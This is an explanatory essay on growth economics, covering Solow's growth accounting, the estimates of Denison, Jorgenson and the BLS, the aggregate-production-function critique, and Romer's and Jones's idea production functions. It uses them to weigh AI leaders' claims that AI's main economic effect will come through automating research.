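# Technical progress as the source of economic growth, and what it implies for judging transformative AI

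## The argument from economic growth to AI research

Economic growth is a rise in the quantity or quality of the goods and services an economy produces. Economists who study long-run growth attribute most of the lasting rise in output per person to technical progress, meaning any change that lets the same labour and capital produce more or better output. Examples include electric motors, hybrid seed, the shipping container and a better way of scheduling hospital beds.

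Several people who lead AI companies have concluded that if technical progress drives growth, and research drives technical progress, then an AI system that can do research should matter far more to the economy than one that answers customers' emails. It would also follow that a system's effect on science and technology is the right test of whether it is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This reasoning rests partly on standard economics and partly on guesses about how research works.

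### Some concepts from growth economics

A hypothetical town of 100 people has one business, a bakery, where ten people each work 40 hours a week and together bake 4,000 loaves a week. Output per person is 40 loaves, because the whole population counts, including children and the retired. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is 10 loaves. If five more townspeople take jobs at the bakery and the ovens can keep up, output per person rises by half but labour productivity stays the same. This kind of growth stops once everyone who can work is working.

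Capital is the equipment used to produce things, such as the bakery's ovens, its building and the software that takes orders. A production function is a rule that gives the output for every combination of inputs. For the bakery, it could be a table with hours of work down the side, ovens across the top and the number of loaves in each cell. Economists usually write it as Y = A · F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology.

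A second oven moves the bakery to another column of the table and might raise loaves per hour from 10 to 12. This is capital deepening, a rise in capital per hour worked. A third oven would add less, because by then the bakers would seldom have to wait for one. Suppose instead that the bakers learn to let the dough rise overnight and get 10% more bread from the same ovens and hours, which raises every number in the table by a tenth. This is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the output per combined unit of labour and capital, written as A in the formula. Economists can't observe A directly, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that the measured inputs do not explain. That part includes the effects of better management, practice and copying from competitors as well as inventions.

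Formal research and development (R&D) is work that an organisation pays for in order to find new knowledge or new products. A yeast company that employs microbiologists to breed a faster strain is doing R&D. The faster strain raises TFP, but so does a discovery made without R&D, such as a baker noticing after ten years that loaves rise better near the back wall.

The last concept is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is high for butter and margarine, since many cooks will switch when the price of either changes, and low for bakers and ovens, since twenty bakers with a single oven produce hardly more bread than ten. When the elasticity is below one, each input is essential and the scarce one limits output.

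### Five premises and a conclusion

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Most lasting growth in output per person comes from technical progress.
2. Technical progress comes from research effort.
3. Research effort is scarce, because it has needed people.
4. AI can supply research effort.
5. No other input will hold progress back for long.

Therefore AI's main economic effect will run through research, and people should judge AI by what it does there.

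The first premise is widely accepted. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal treat innovation as the chief source of growth in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda they drafted in 2024. But they list as open questions how far AI will automate discovery (the fourth premise) and where the bottlenecks will lie (the fifth).

The argument depends heavily on what "research effort" means in the second premise. If it includes anyone who finds a better way of doing anything, even a baker, the premise is nearly true by definition, but an AI system in a laboratory then supplies only part of that effort. If it means formal R&D, the premise is an empirical claim about how much TFP growth comes from laboratories and engineering departments, and that share could be well below 100%.

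The third premise is partly demographic, since raising and training a researcher takes more than twenty years. It is also partly historical. In *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith recalls a widespread worry from a few years ago that, as the easier discoveries ran out, science needed ever more researchers to keep going at a fraction of its old pace. AI would loosen that constraint because a trained model can run in as many copies as the available chips allow. Whether those copies would then have to wait for something else, such as the result of an experiment, depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and the other inputs to research. The fifth premise in effect assumes that this elasticity is high, or that AI can soon make the other inputs plentiful too.

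Even if all five premises are true, the word "main" in the conclusion does not follow, because the premises cover only what AI would do in research, not what the same AI would do in offices, warehouses and hospitals. The first premise also describes a past in which nobody could manufacture workers. Extra labour could not raise output per person for long because, as in the bakery example, there were only so many people to hire. AI that can stand in for workers of every kind removes that limit, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that standard growth models predict much faster growth as AI approaches being a perfect substitute for labour in general.

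### Who reasons this way

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has stated the argument's first premise most plainly: "most real economic growth comes from scientific and technological progress". He said this in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, when asked what would impress him in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the range of mental work. He chose a system that significantly raises the rate of scientific discovery, which is the argument's yardstick, and gave the premise as his reason. He added that he did not know whether this was the right definition. A minute earlier he had used a different yardstick, whether the global economy feels any different after a model's release, which would cover every use of AI.

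Both strands recur in Altman's later essays. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he compares AI to the transistor, which spread through almost all of the economy, and asks readers to imagine a million junior virtual co-workers in each field of knowledge work. He then predicts that science will probably move much faster and that this effect "may surpass everything else". In *The Gentle Singularity*, four months later, he calls scientific progress the biggest driver of overall progress and names intelligence and energy as the fundamental limits on it, which is a version of the third premise with energy added as a scarce input. He thinks the use of AI to speed up AI research is perhaps the most significant thing about AI. But the same essay also describes growth through ordinary production, with humanoid robots digging minerals, driving trucks and running factories to build more robots.

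Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of how the fourth and fifth premises might work. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, starts from the economic idea of marginal returns. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, how soon it helps, and what becomes scarce once intelligence is abundant. He has in mind an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

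Amodei puts the returns in biology very high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, typically a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He offers three signs that talent is the limit. A few people make these discoveries repeatedly. Many of the discoveries come late. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see its use. Successful projects also often began small, without massive funding. He therefore forecasts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. The CRISPR case does suggest that an available idea went unnoticed. Repeated success is weaker evidence, because funders also give the best laboratories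 to people who have already succeeded.

Amodei accepts the fifth premise only with qualifications. Cells take time to grow, particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and laws and habits slow progress. He expects such limits to be severe at first, and intelligence to get around many of them later, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. Physical laws would still apply. Because experiments take time and some must follow others, he forecasts that biology will speed up at least tenfold, rather than a hundredfold. He does not rule out even 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, since some delay would remain however many experiments ran in parallel.

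It is less clear that Amodei accepts the conclusion. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, count him among those who do. Their reasons are that three of his five topics concern R&D and that he never clearly argues for fast growth from wide deployment. But Amodei chose the topics for their direct effect on the quality of life, and he mentions robotics and manufacturing as uses he is leaving aside. He is also less confident that AI can deliver economic growth than that it can invent technologies. In his "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technologies.

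Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, starts from science. McDowell (2026) reports that he told investors in 2010 that he planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he describes looking for "root node" problems, whose solution opens new branches of research. Protein folding was one, and his company's AlphaFold system predicted the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science. He would judge a candidate for AGI partly by its ability to invent, for example by whether a system whose knowledge stopped in 1910 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

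Hassabis connects this to the economy through particular technologies. He told Fortune (2026) that a golden era of discovery would arrive within 10 to 15 years, with new medicines and with materials that make fusion or better solar power possible, and he called the result "radical abundance". In July 2026, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, he put the possible impact at ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. These forecasts do not estimate how much past growth came from research, so they rely on the first two premises without supporting them.

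The United States government has adopted much of the same reasoning. On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to apply AI to scientific research. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens by crediting American progress and prosperity to scientific discovery and technological innovation, and it provides for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research workflows. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds the third premise, that science now needs more researchers to achieve the same outputs, and the fourth, that AI could cut years of research to weeks or months. McKenzie reported for the American Institute of Physics that the department's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

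The order is more cautious than the essays about the fifth premise, at least in what it funds and organises. It directs the department to assemble computing power and datasets and to review which federal laboratories have robots that can run experiments under AI direction, evidently in the expectation that inputs other than intelligence would be scarce. It also does not rank research above other uses of AI. Trump lists a more productive workforce among the mission's benefits, alongside faster discovery and national security.

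### The weak claim and the strong claim

These statements mix two claims. The weaker one is that automated research would add a lot to economic growth. Critics of the growth argument accept this claim. Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI think that a technology able to automate R&D entirely, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, so an increase of that size would more than double the recent rate. But the claim depends on AI being able to do a researcher's whole job, including laboratory work, and it leaves open when that will happen.

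The strong claim is that AI's contribution to research will be worth more than everything else AI does in the economy. Erdil and Barnett reject this because they expect the automation of ordinary work to be worth more. Altman came closest to asserting it in February 2025, but he said only "may", which Erdil and Barnett changed to "likely" in their summary. The case for the Genesis Mission requires only the weak claim, since a government can have good reason to speed up research without believing that research is the best use of AI.

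If the strong claim is right, the abilities most worth measuring are those of a scientist, such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments. If it is wrong, a system's skill at office software and routine tasks better predicts its future economic effect. The order of events may differ too. AI that masters research first would accelerate science while most people still had their jobs, but if research is among the last kinds of work that AI can fully take over, waves of job losses would come before the acceleration.

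## How much growth is due to technical progress

Economists use growth accounting to test the argument's first premise, that most lasting growth in output per person comes from technical progress. The method divides output growth into the contributions of labour, capital and total factor productivity (TFP). In a 1957 paper, *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, the economist Robert Solow gave the method its standard form and credited technology with seven eighths of the rise in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. In current official figures for the United States, TFP accounts for less than half. Much of the difference comes from what economists count as an input. The lower figure also leaves out the investment that better technology brings about.

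### Solow's equation

Solow began with the production function Y = A · F(K, L). Over a year, output can grow because technology improves, because capital grows or because people work more hours. To a close approximation:

growth of Y = growth of A + e_K × growth of K + e_L × growth of L

Here e_K is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%, and e_L is the same figure for labour. But nobody can observe e_K or e_L for a whole economy, because capital and labour usually grow together.

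Solow inferred them from incomes, which takes two assumptions. He assumed that firms pay each input its marginal product, meaning the extra output that one more unit of it brings. If an extra oven adds $1,000 worth of bread a year, its owner earns $1,000 a year. Capital's total income is then its marginal product times the amount of capital, and dividing that income by output gives e_K. So e_K equals the capital share, α, which economists can read from the national accounts. Solow also assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling capital and labour together doubles output. In that case e_K and e_L add up to one, and e_L is 1 − α. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides leaves:

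growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital per hour

Suppose α is one third, capital per hour grows by 3% a year and output per hour grows by 2%. Capital deepening then contributes one percentage point of the growth in output per hour, and TFP growth must account for the other.

### American growth from 1909 to 1949

Solow applied the equation to the American economy outside farming. In constant dollars, output per man-hour rose from $0.623 in 1909 to $1.275 in 1949, an increase of 65 cents. By adding up the yearly growth of A, he obtained an index of technology that rose from 1 to 1.809 over the same period. Dividing $1.275 by 1.809 gives $0.705, which is what an hour of work would have produced with the capital of 1949 and the technology of 1909. Extra capital accounts for the rise from $0.623 to $0.705, about 8 cents or one eighth of the increase, and technology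 accounts for the other seven eighths. Comparing average growth rates instead, which is closer to the equation, gives technology about 83%.

In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), Solow called this result startling and said he had expected capital to matter more. But he had qualified it from the start. He used "technical change" to mean any shift in the production function, including one that came from better education. His data counted an hour of a labourer's work the same as an hour of an engineer's, so gains from a more educated workforce were counted as technical change. The result also varied over time. Between 1909 and 1929, capital explained about a third of the growth in output per hour.

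Another caveat is that an innovation may have to be embodied in new equipment before it raises output. A railway, for example, gains nothing from the invention of the diesel locomotive until it buys one. If most innovations work this way, the pace of investment limits how fast technology raises output, and the contributions of the two are harder to separate. By 1958 Solow had a model that allowed for this. He expected it to fit the data better than his first one, but it did not. Edward Denison, an economist at the Brookings Institution who spent decades refining growth accounting, concluded that the idea explained nothing further.

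The evidence from other countries was more favourable. Solow described Edward Wolff's comparison of seven large economies between 1880 and 1979, in which total factor productivity grew faster where investment was faster. Solow liked the explanation that investment had brought a common pool of inventions into use. But he admitted that investment might have been more profitable in countries good at exploiting technology, or that some third factor might have raised both.

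### Measuring the inputs better

Moses Abramovitz had found a similarly large residual before Solow but was more cautious about it, calling it "a measure of our ignorance", as *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* recounts. Economists spent the next three decades trying to make the residual smaller.

Denison estimated that American business output grew by 3.1% a year between 1929 and 1982, and he divided that growth among its sources. He credited a quarter of it to more labour, 16% to better-educated workers and 12% to capital. A further 11% came from moving people and equipment to more productive uses, chiefly out of farming, and another 11% from economies of scale, a figure that Solow considered very insecure. He attributed 34% to the growth of knowledge. These shares add up to 109% because other changes, possibly including spending on the environment, held measured output back. Solow's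 original method would have put everything except labour and capital into the residual, which would have been about 63% of growth, with new knowledge making up a little over half of it.

Knowledge accounts for a larger share of growth in Denison's figures for output per person employed, which grew by 1.7% a year. Its share is 64%, and education's is 30%. These shares are higher because average hours per employee fell, and the other sources offset that loss.

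Dale Jorgenson, who began similar work with Zvi Griliches in the 1960s, extended the idea to capital. Renting a $10,000 computer for a year costs much more than renting $10,000 worth of warehouse, because the computer will soon be worthless. If firms pay capital its marginal product, the computer must add more to each year's output. An economy that moves from warehouses to computers therefore has more capital input, even if the total value of its capital stays the same. Jorgenson (1991), in *Productivity and Economic Growth*, sorted capital into 169 kinds and labour into 160, and weighted each by what it cost to rent or employ. TFP then accounted for only 21.6% of the growth of American output between 1947 and 1985. He concluded that growth in capital and labour had driven the expansion.

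Jorgenson's 21.6% is a share of the growth in total output, which rose partly because Americans worked more hours. For output per hour, his figures imply a TFP share of about 34%. If he had counted hours and capital without adjusting for their quality, as Solow did, the same figures would have given a residual of about 80%. So almost all of the gap between the two economists' estimates comes from how they treated the quality of inputs, and very little from the different decades they studied.

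Better inputs are sometimes the result of technical progress. When a firm replaces a computer with one that is twice as fast, statisticians may record it as additional capital. An advance in chip design then counts as TFP growth for the chipmaker and as capital deepening for every firm that buys the chip. American statisticians also treat companies' R&D as an investment, so part of its return appears under capital. A smaller TFP residual is therefore compatible with a large role for new ideas. More schooling doesn't require technical progress, since a country can educate more of its people without inventing anything.

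The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the latest official breakdown. Output per hour in American private business outside farming grew by 2.0% a year between 1987 and 2025. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce 0.3, and TFP 0.9 (the parts exceed the total because of rounding). TFP therefore accounted for about 45% of the growth. Its share was between 40% and 48% in each of the Bureau's four periods since 1990, although TFP growth fell from 1.3% a year in 2000–07 to 0.6% in 2007–19.

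| Estimate | Period | Growth in | Adjustment for the quality of inputs | Share left to TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solow's 1957 paper | 1909–49 | Output per hour | None | 83–88% |
| Denison, as reported by Solow | 1929–82 | Output per person employed | Education, with reallocation and scale also separated out | 64% (knowledge only) |
| Jorgenson | 1947–85 | Output per hour | 160 kinds of labour, 169 kinds of capital | About 34% |
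| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1987–2025 | Output per hour | Age, education and sex of workers; up to 90 kinds of capital | About 45% |

### The investment that technical progress induces

An accounting share shows how fast each source of growth rose, but not how much growth there would have been without that source. If technology had stopped improving in 1987, American firms would probably have added capital more slowly because of diminishing returns.

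A simple model shows why saving more raises output but does not keep it growing. Suppose that output per hour is the cube root of capital per hour, which corresponds to a capital share of one third. People save and invest a fifth of their income, 5% of the capital wears out each year, and total hours stay the same. With 8 units of capital per hour, output is 2. Saving and wear are both 0.4, so the capital stock does not grow. If people double their saving rate, capital grows for some years and settles at about 22.6 units, where output is 2.83. Output is then 41% higher, but annual wear has nearly tripled and again equals saving, so growth stops.

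Solow's 1956 growth model implied that saving more raises the growth rate only for a time, whereas earlier writers on poor countries had often maintained that the way to grow permanently faster was to save more. Boianovsky and Hoover (2009), in *The Neoclassical Growth Model and Twentieth-Century Economics*, credit the Australian economist Trevor Swan with first showing that the effect is temporary, also in 1956.

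Technical progress keeps capital growing. Suppose it raises output by 0.8% with the same capital and hours. Saving rises by 0.8% too, and so, after a while, does capital. With a capital share of one third, the extra capital adds another 0.27% to output, the saving from that adds 0.09%, and so on. The sum comes to 1.2%. The general formula follows from Solow's equation. In the long run capital per hour grows as fast as output per hour, so if TFP grows at rate g:

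growth of output per hour = g + α × growth of output per hour

growth of output per hour = g / (1 − α)

Between 1988 and 2022, American TFP grew by about 0.8% a year and output per hour by 1.9%, so the accounting share of technical progress was 42%. Dividing 0.8% by 1 − α, with the capital share α at one third, gives 1.2%, or about 63% of the growth. If the model is right, this is the causal share, the part of growth that would not have happened without technical progress, and it rises with α. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) reports that the capital share had risen to 38.7% by 2012, which would make the causal share 69%.

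Jones makes this adjustment by measuring capital relative to output instead of hours, so that growth in capital that only keeps pace with output is credited to TFP. He finds that output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013, of which 2.0 points came from TFP, 0.3 from the make-up of the workforce and 0.1 from a rise in the ratio of capital to output. TFP's share was therefore 80%. It was higher before 1973, but from 1973 to 1990 it was only half, 0.8 points out of 1.6. The entire slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s appears in TFP growth, and Jones notes that economists have never convincingly explained that slowdown.

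In the basic Solow model, technical progress accounts for 100% of long-run growth in output per hour, because once the ratio of capital to output is constant, output per hour can grow only if technology improves. The actual figures are lower because real economies have not reached that point. In the United States, the workforce became better educated and capital grew somewhat faster than output. Neither can continue indefinitely, since people will not spend ever more years at school and extra capital has diminishing returns. The 100% figure is therefore a deduction about the distant future, and it depends on diminishing returns, which might disappear if machines could replace workers in every task.

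### The accounting identity

All of these estimates treat a national economy as if it had one production function, which some economists consider illegitimate. Felipe and McCombie (2024) review the objections in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"*. In the 1950s Joan Robinson, of the University of Cambridge, asked what unit capital could be measured in. Lathes and lorries have no common physical unit, so statisticians add up their values, but these values depend on the rate of profit that the theory is supposed to explain. Franklin Fisher later worked out the conditions under which the production functions of many firms can be combined into a single one for the whole economy. No real economy meets these conditions, which require, for instance, that all firms produce the same mixture of goods.

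The objection that Felipe and McCombie consider decisive needs only some algebra. By definition, the value of output equals the wages and profits that firms pay out:

Y = wL + rK

where w is the wage per hour and r is the rate of profit on capital. Written in growth rates and rearranged, this becomes:

growth of Y − (1 − α) × growth of L − α × growth of K = (1 − α) × growth of w + α × growth of r

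Solow's residual always equals the average of wage growth and profit-rate growth, weighted by labour's and capital's shares of income, whatever the technology is like and even if no aggregate production function exists. In the United States the profit rate and the shares of income were roughly constant over Solow's period, and labour's share was 70–75%. Wages therefore had to grow about as fast as output per hour, and the residual had to be about three quarters of that growth. For this reason, Felipe and McCombie do not find Solow's result surprising.

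Solow had also fitted production functions to his corrected data and found an almost perfect fit. In 1974 Anwar Shaikh invented data that spelled the word "HUMBUG" when plotted, gave them the same profit share as Solow's, and got an excellent fit too. Solow answered that a production function fitted directly to Shaikh's numbers, without using the income shares, failed badly. Shaikh replied that it failed only because Solow had assumed that technology grows in a straight line, and that a more flexible curve restored the fit. Shaikh's example shows that a close fit is not evidence for the theory.

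The residual itself is harder to dismiss. If workers had only received more machines of the same kinds, diminishing returns should have pushed the profit rate down as wages rose. Instead, wages roughly doubled while the profit rate held steady, so something else must have raised the value that a given amount of labour and capital produced. The identity restates this fact without explaining it. But calling the cause technical progress requires Solow's assumption that wages and profits reflect marginal products. If profits had held up because firms gained the power to overcharge, part of the residual would measure that power.

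Most growth economists defend the aggregate production function on practical grounds. Jones concedes that nobody believes the conditions for it hold, but argues that economists have learned a good deal by looking at the data through a much simpler model. Jorgenson tested the simplification by comparing the aggregate with separate accounts for 37 industries. Over 1947–85, the industries' productivity growth added up to 0.88% a year, against 0.71% for the aggregate. He judged this close enough for long-run trends, but the discrepancy was large for some shorter periods, including 1973–79, and he thought the aggregate model had become an obstacle to understanding the slowdown. Temple (2010), in *Aggregate production functions, growth economics, and the part-time tyranny of the identity*, accepts that the problem is real but thinks Felipe and McCombie sometimes exaggerate its scope. A rejoinder,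 *Aggregate Production Functions and the Accounting Identity Critique*, rejects even this compromise.

The algebra is a bigger problem for the causal share than for the accounting share. In any economy where capital and output grow at the same rate, TFP growth is 1 − α times the growth of output per hour. Dividing it by 1 − α then attributes all of the growth to TFP, whatever the true cause was. The roughly steady ratio of capital to output in the United States is consistent with technical progress causing investment, but it is equally consistent with investment bringing new methods with it, as in the explanation that Solow favoured for Wolff's seven countries. Using the formula means assuming that technical progress causes investment, so support for that assumption has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the argument about diminishing returns.

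### What the first premise may claim

The premise that most growth comes from technical progress holds up best for output per hour over several decades in a rich country. Technical progress in the broad sense directly accounts for somewhat under half of recent American growth in output per hour, and for roughly two thirds if we also count the investment that follows it, so "most" is fair on the second count. The premise is weaker for the growth of the whole economy, which is what people usually mean by economic growth, because some of that comes from a larger workforce. In Denison's accounts, the growth of knowledge explains only about a third of total growth. Sam Altman stated the premise for economic growth as a whole, which is true only on a generous reading.

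TFP also covers more than inventions and better methods, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes returns to scale and the reallocation of resources in it. When a farmworker takes a job in a more productive factory, TFP rises even though nobody has discovered anything. Gains of this kind eventually run out, because the number of farmworkers who can move is limited. This supports the premise in the very long run, when new knowledge would be the main source of growth left, but it makes it harder to infer the share due to new knowledge from TFP in a particular period. TFP also combines the effects of better machines and better ways of working, which Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since tried to separate by doing the accounting task by task. Growth accounting does not show how much of TFP growth comes from formal research either, and the first premise can hold even if that part is small.

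## Why ideas can sustain growth, and why they need ever more researchers

Growth accounting measures technical progress but does not explain it. The leading explanation starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at the same time, so new ideas can keep raising output per person long after extra machines would have stopped helping. But American evidence since the 1930s suggests that each further advance takes more research than the last, so steady growth has needed a growing number of researchers.

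### Why ideas differ from machines

An oven can bake only one batch at a time. A second bakery in the hypothetical town would need its own ovens, but its bakers could let their dough rise overnight without stopping the first bakery from doing the same. Economists call the oven rival and the method nonrival. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of office software. A million office workers need a million computers, but programmers have to write a spreadsheet program only once.

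Ten ovens are less useful to each baker when a hundred bakers share them than when ten do, but a recipe is equally useful to each baker no matter how many use it. Output per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which helped win him a Nobel Prize in 2018. Suppose the town builds an exact copy of its bakery, hires ten more equally good bakers and buys twice as much flour. Output doubles from 4,000 loaves a week to 8,000, because the new bakery can use the same knowledge of how to make bread. If the bakers also discover how to get twice as much bread from the same hours and ovens, output doubles again to 16,000. In the production function Y = A · F(K, L), doubling capital (K) and labour (L) doubles output (Y), and doubling technology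 (A) as well quadruples it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, because doubling every input, including ideas, more than doubles output.

Increasing returns make it hard to pay for research. Solow's accounting assumed that labour and capital each earn their marginal product. When doubling both exactly doubles output, these payments use up the whole value of output and leave nothing for the inventor of a new design. A firm that pays for research therefore needs a patent or a secret that lets it charge more than its production costs, at least for a time. In Romer's model, firms hire researchers to earn these profits. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt added that each improved product takes the profits of the one it replaces, which they called creative destruction.

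Sustained growth began only about two centuries ago. Nonrivalry does not explain this timing, since people could always copy one another's methods. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics with Aghion and Howitt, attributes the delay to a lack of knowledge about why techniques worked. Earlier craftsmen often knew only that a technique worked, so they could improve it only by trial and error, and progress soon petered out. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, scientists and craftsmen in Europe began to exchange what they knew. Explanations then led to better techniques, which gave scientists new instruments and new puzzles. Mokyr also thinks that growth needed a society willing to let new methods displace old ones.

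### The idea production function

Growth economists describe the relation between research and progress with an idea production function:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) L^λ

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology, A is the current level of technology, and L is research effort rather than all labour. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

The exponent λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress at a given time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises growth by only 41%, perhaps because many of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a research team of fixed size achieves half as much growth once technology has doubled. If β is 3, it achieves an eighth as much.

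Because g_A is a percentage, it falls when the yearly gain stays constant. Suppose a team of wheat breeders adds one bushel per acre to the yield every year. When the yield is 50 bushels, this is growth of 2% a year, but at 100 bushels it is only 1%. The breeders still add as many bushels each year, but their research productivity, which growth economists define as the growth rate divided by research effort, has halved. This is the case where β is 1. When β is above 1, the team's yearly gain shrinks in bushels too. Economists use percentages because they want to explain exponential growth, such as the rise of about 2% a year in American output per person over the past 150 years.

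In Romer's model β is 0 and λ is 1, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth every year, however advanced technology becomes. A government that permanently paid for 10% more researchers would permanently raise the growth rate by a tenth, say from 2% to 2.2%.

In 1995 Charles Jones objected that this did not fit the American record. Output per person had grown at a roughly steady rate since 1870, while research effort had increased enormously. If β were 0, growth should have sped up in proportion. Jones proposed that β is greater than 0, so that more and more research is needed to keep growth steady. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Growth still comes from people's decisions to do research, as in Romer's model, but a larger research budget cannot permanently raise the growth rate.

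The steady growth rate follows from the formula. For g_A to stay constant, A^(−β) L^λ must stay constant too. If technology grows at the rate g_A, then A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A. If research effort grows at the rate n, then L^λ grows at the rate λ × n. The two cancel out when β × g_A = λ × n, which gives:

g_A = λn / β

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows by 3% a year. Technology then grows by 1% a year. After 23 years there are twice as many researchers, and technology is 26% better. Since 1.26 cubed is 2, each researcher now contributes half as much growth as before. Twice as many researchers therefore still produce growth of 1% a year.

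A single permanent increase in research effort raises growth only temporarily, though the effect can last a century or more. If the number of researchers doubles overnight and then resumes its growth of 3% a year, technology at first grows by 2% a year instead of 1%. The extra growth fades as the easier ideas run out, and technology ends up 26% above the path it would otherwise have followed. Jones calculates that half of the extra growth would be gone after 14 years if β is 3, but only after 203 years if β is 0.2.

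### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Several economists defended Romer's assumption by pointing out that a growing economy makes more kinds of products. If the number of products rises as fast as the number of researchers, the number of researchers per product stays the same. Each team could then improve its product at a constant percentage rate, even though the totals for the whole economy seem to contradict his assumption.

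*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests this by measuring research productivity for particular products as well as for the economy. In most cases, it calculates research effort by dividing R&D spending by the average pay of university-educated men. If a company spends $10 million and such men earn $100,000 on average, its research effort counts as 100 researchers, even if it spent some of the money on equipment. Without this step, research effort would seem to grow whenever pay rose, even if no more people were doing research.

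The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives these results for the United States, with β calculated on the assumption that λ is 1:

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (TFP) | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Maize yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
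| Maize yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Soybean yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |

For the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5% a year, halving roughly every 13 years. Most of the 41-fold fall comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, which brought no increase in growth, and the rest from a decline in TFP growth.

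The chip industry has the most precise measure of progress. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. To measure the research effort behind this growth, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of some forty chip firms and equipment makers. They included early leaders that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild, because leaving them out would have made research effort seem to grow faster than it did. Even by their most conservative count, research productivity fell by a factor of eight.

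Chips have the lowest β in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's, because chip technology advanced so much. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while research productivity fell 18-fold. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by only about 1.5%. For the same proportional improvement in technology, research productivity therefore fell much less for chips than for the economy as a whole.

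For crops, progress meant growth in average yields on American farms, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The results depend on which research is counted. For cotton, research productivity fell nearly fourfold if only seed research is counted, but it rose if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. Yields are an incomplete measure of progress in farming, but according to the OECD, broader measures of American agricultural technology also show a slowdown that changes in climate or pests do not easily explain.

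For medicine, Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life gained from falling death rates and measured research effort by counting publications or clinical trials. In the mid-1980s, each published breast cancer trial corresponded to a gain of about 16 years of life per 100,000 people. By 2006, it was less than one year. But research productivity for cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder. The estimates also depend heavily on how research effort is measured. For all cancers together, research productivity fell nearly fivefold per clinical trial but only 1.2-fold per publication. The number of published trials can also grow because journals and regulators change their practices, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

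The same study covers publicly traded companies, using growth in sales, employment or market value to measure new ideas. Research productivity within a company fell by about 9% a year on average, and stayed roughly constant in fewer than one company in twenty. Sales can grow for reasons unrelated to ideas, but the result counts against the defence of Romer's assumption, because that defence implies that research productivity within each company or product should have held steady.

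These results make a β of 0 very hard to defend. They are weaker evidence that each researcher now makes fewer discoveries. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", and Teresa Fort and colleagues have since argued that growth has become harder to find but ideas have not. Companies may also have moved towards research that protects their existing products from competitors, which would lower research productivity even if good ideas were as plentiful as before.

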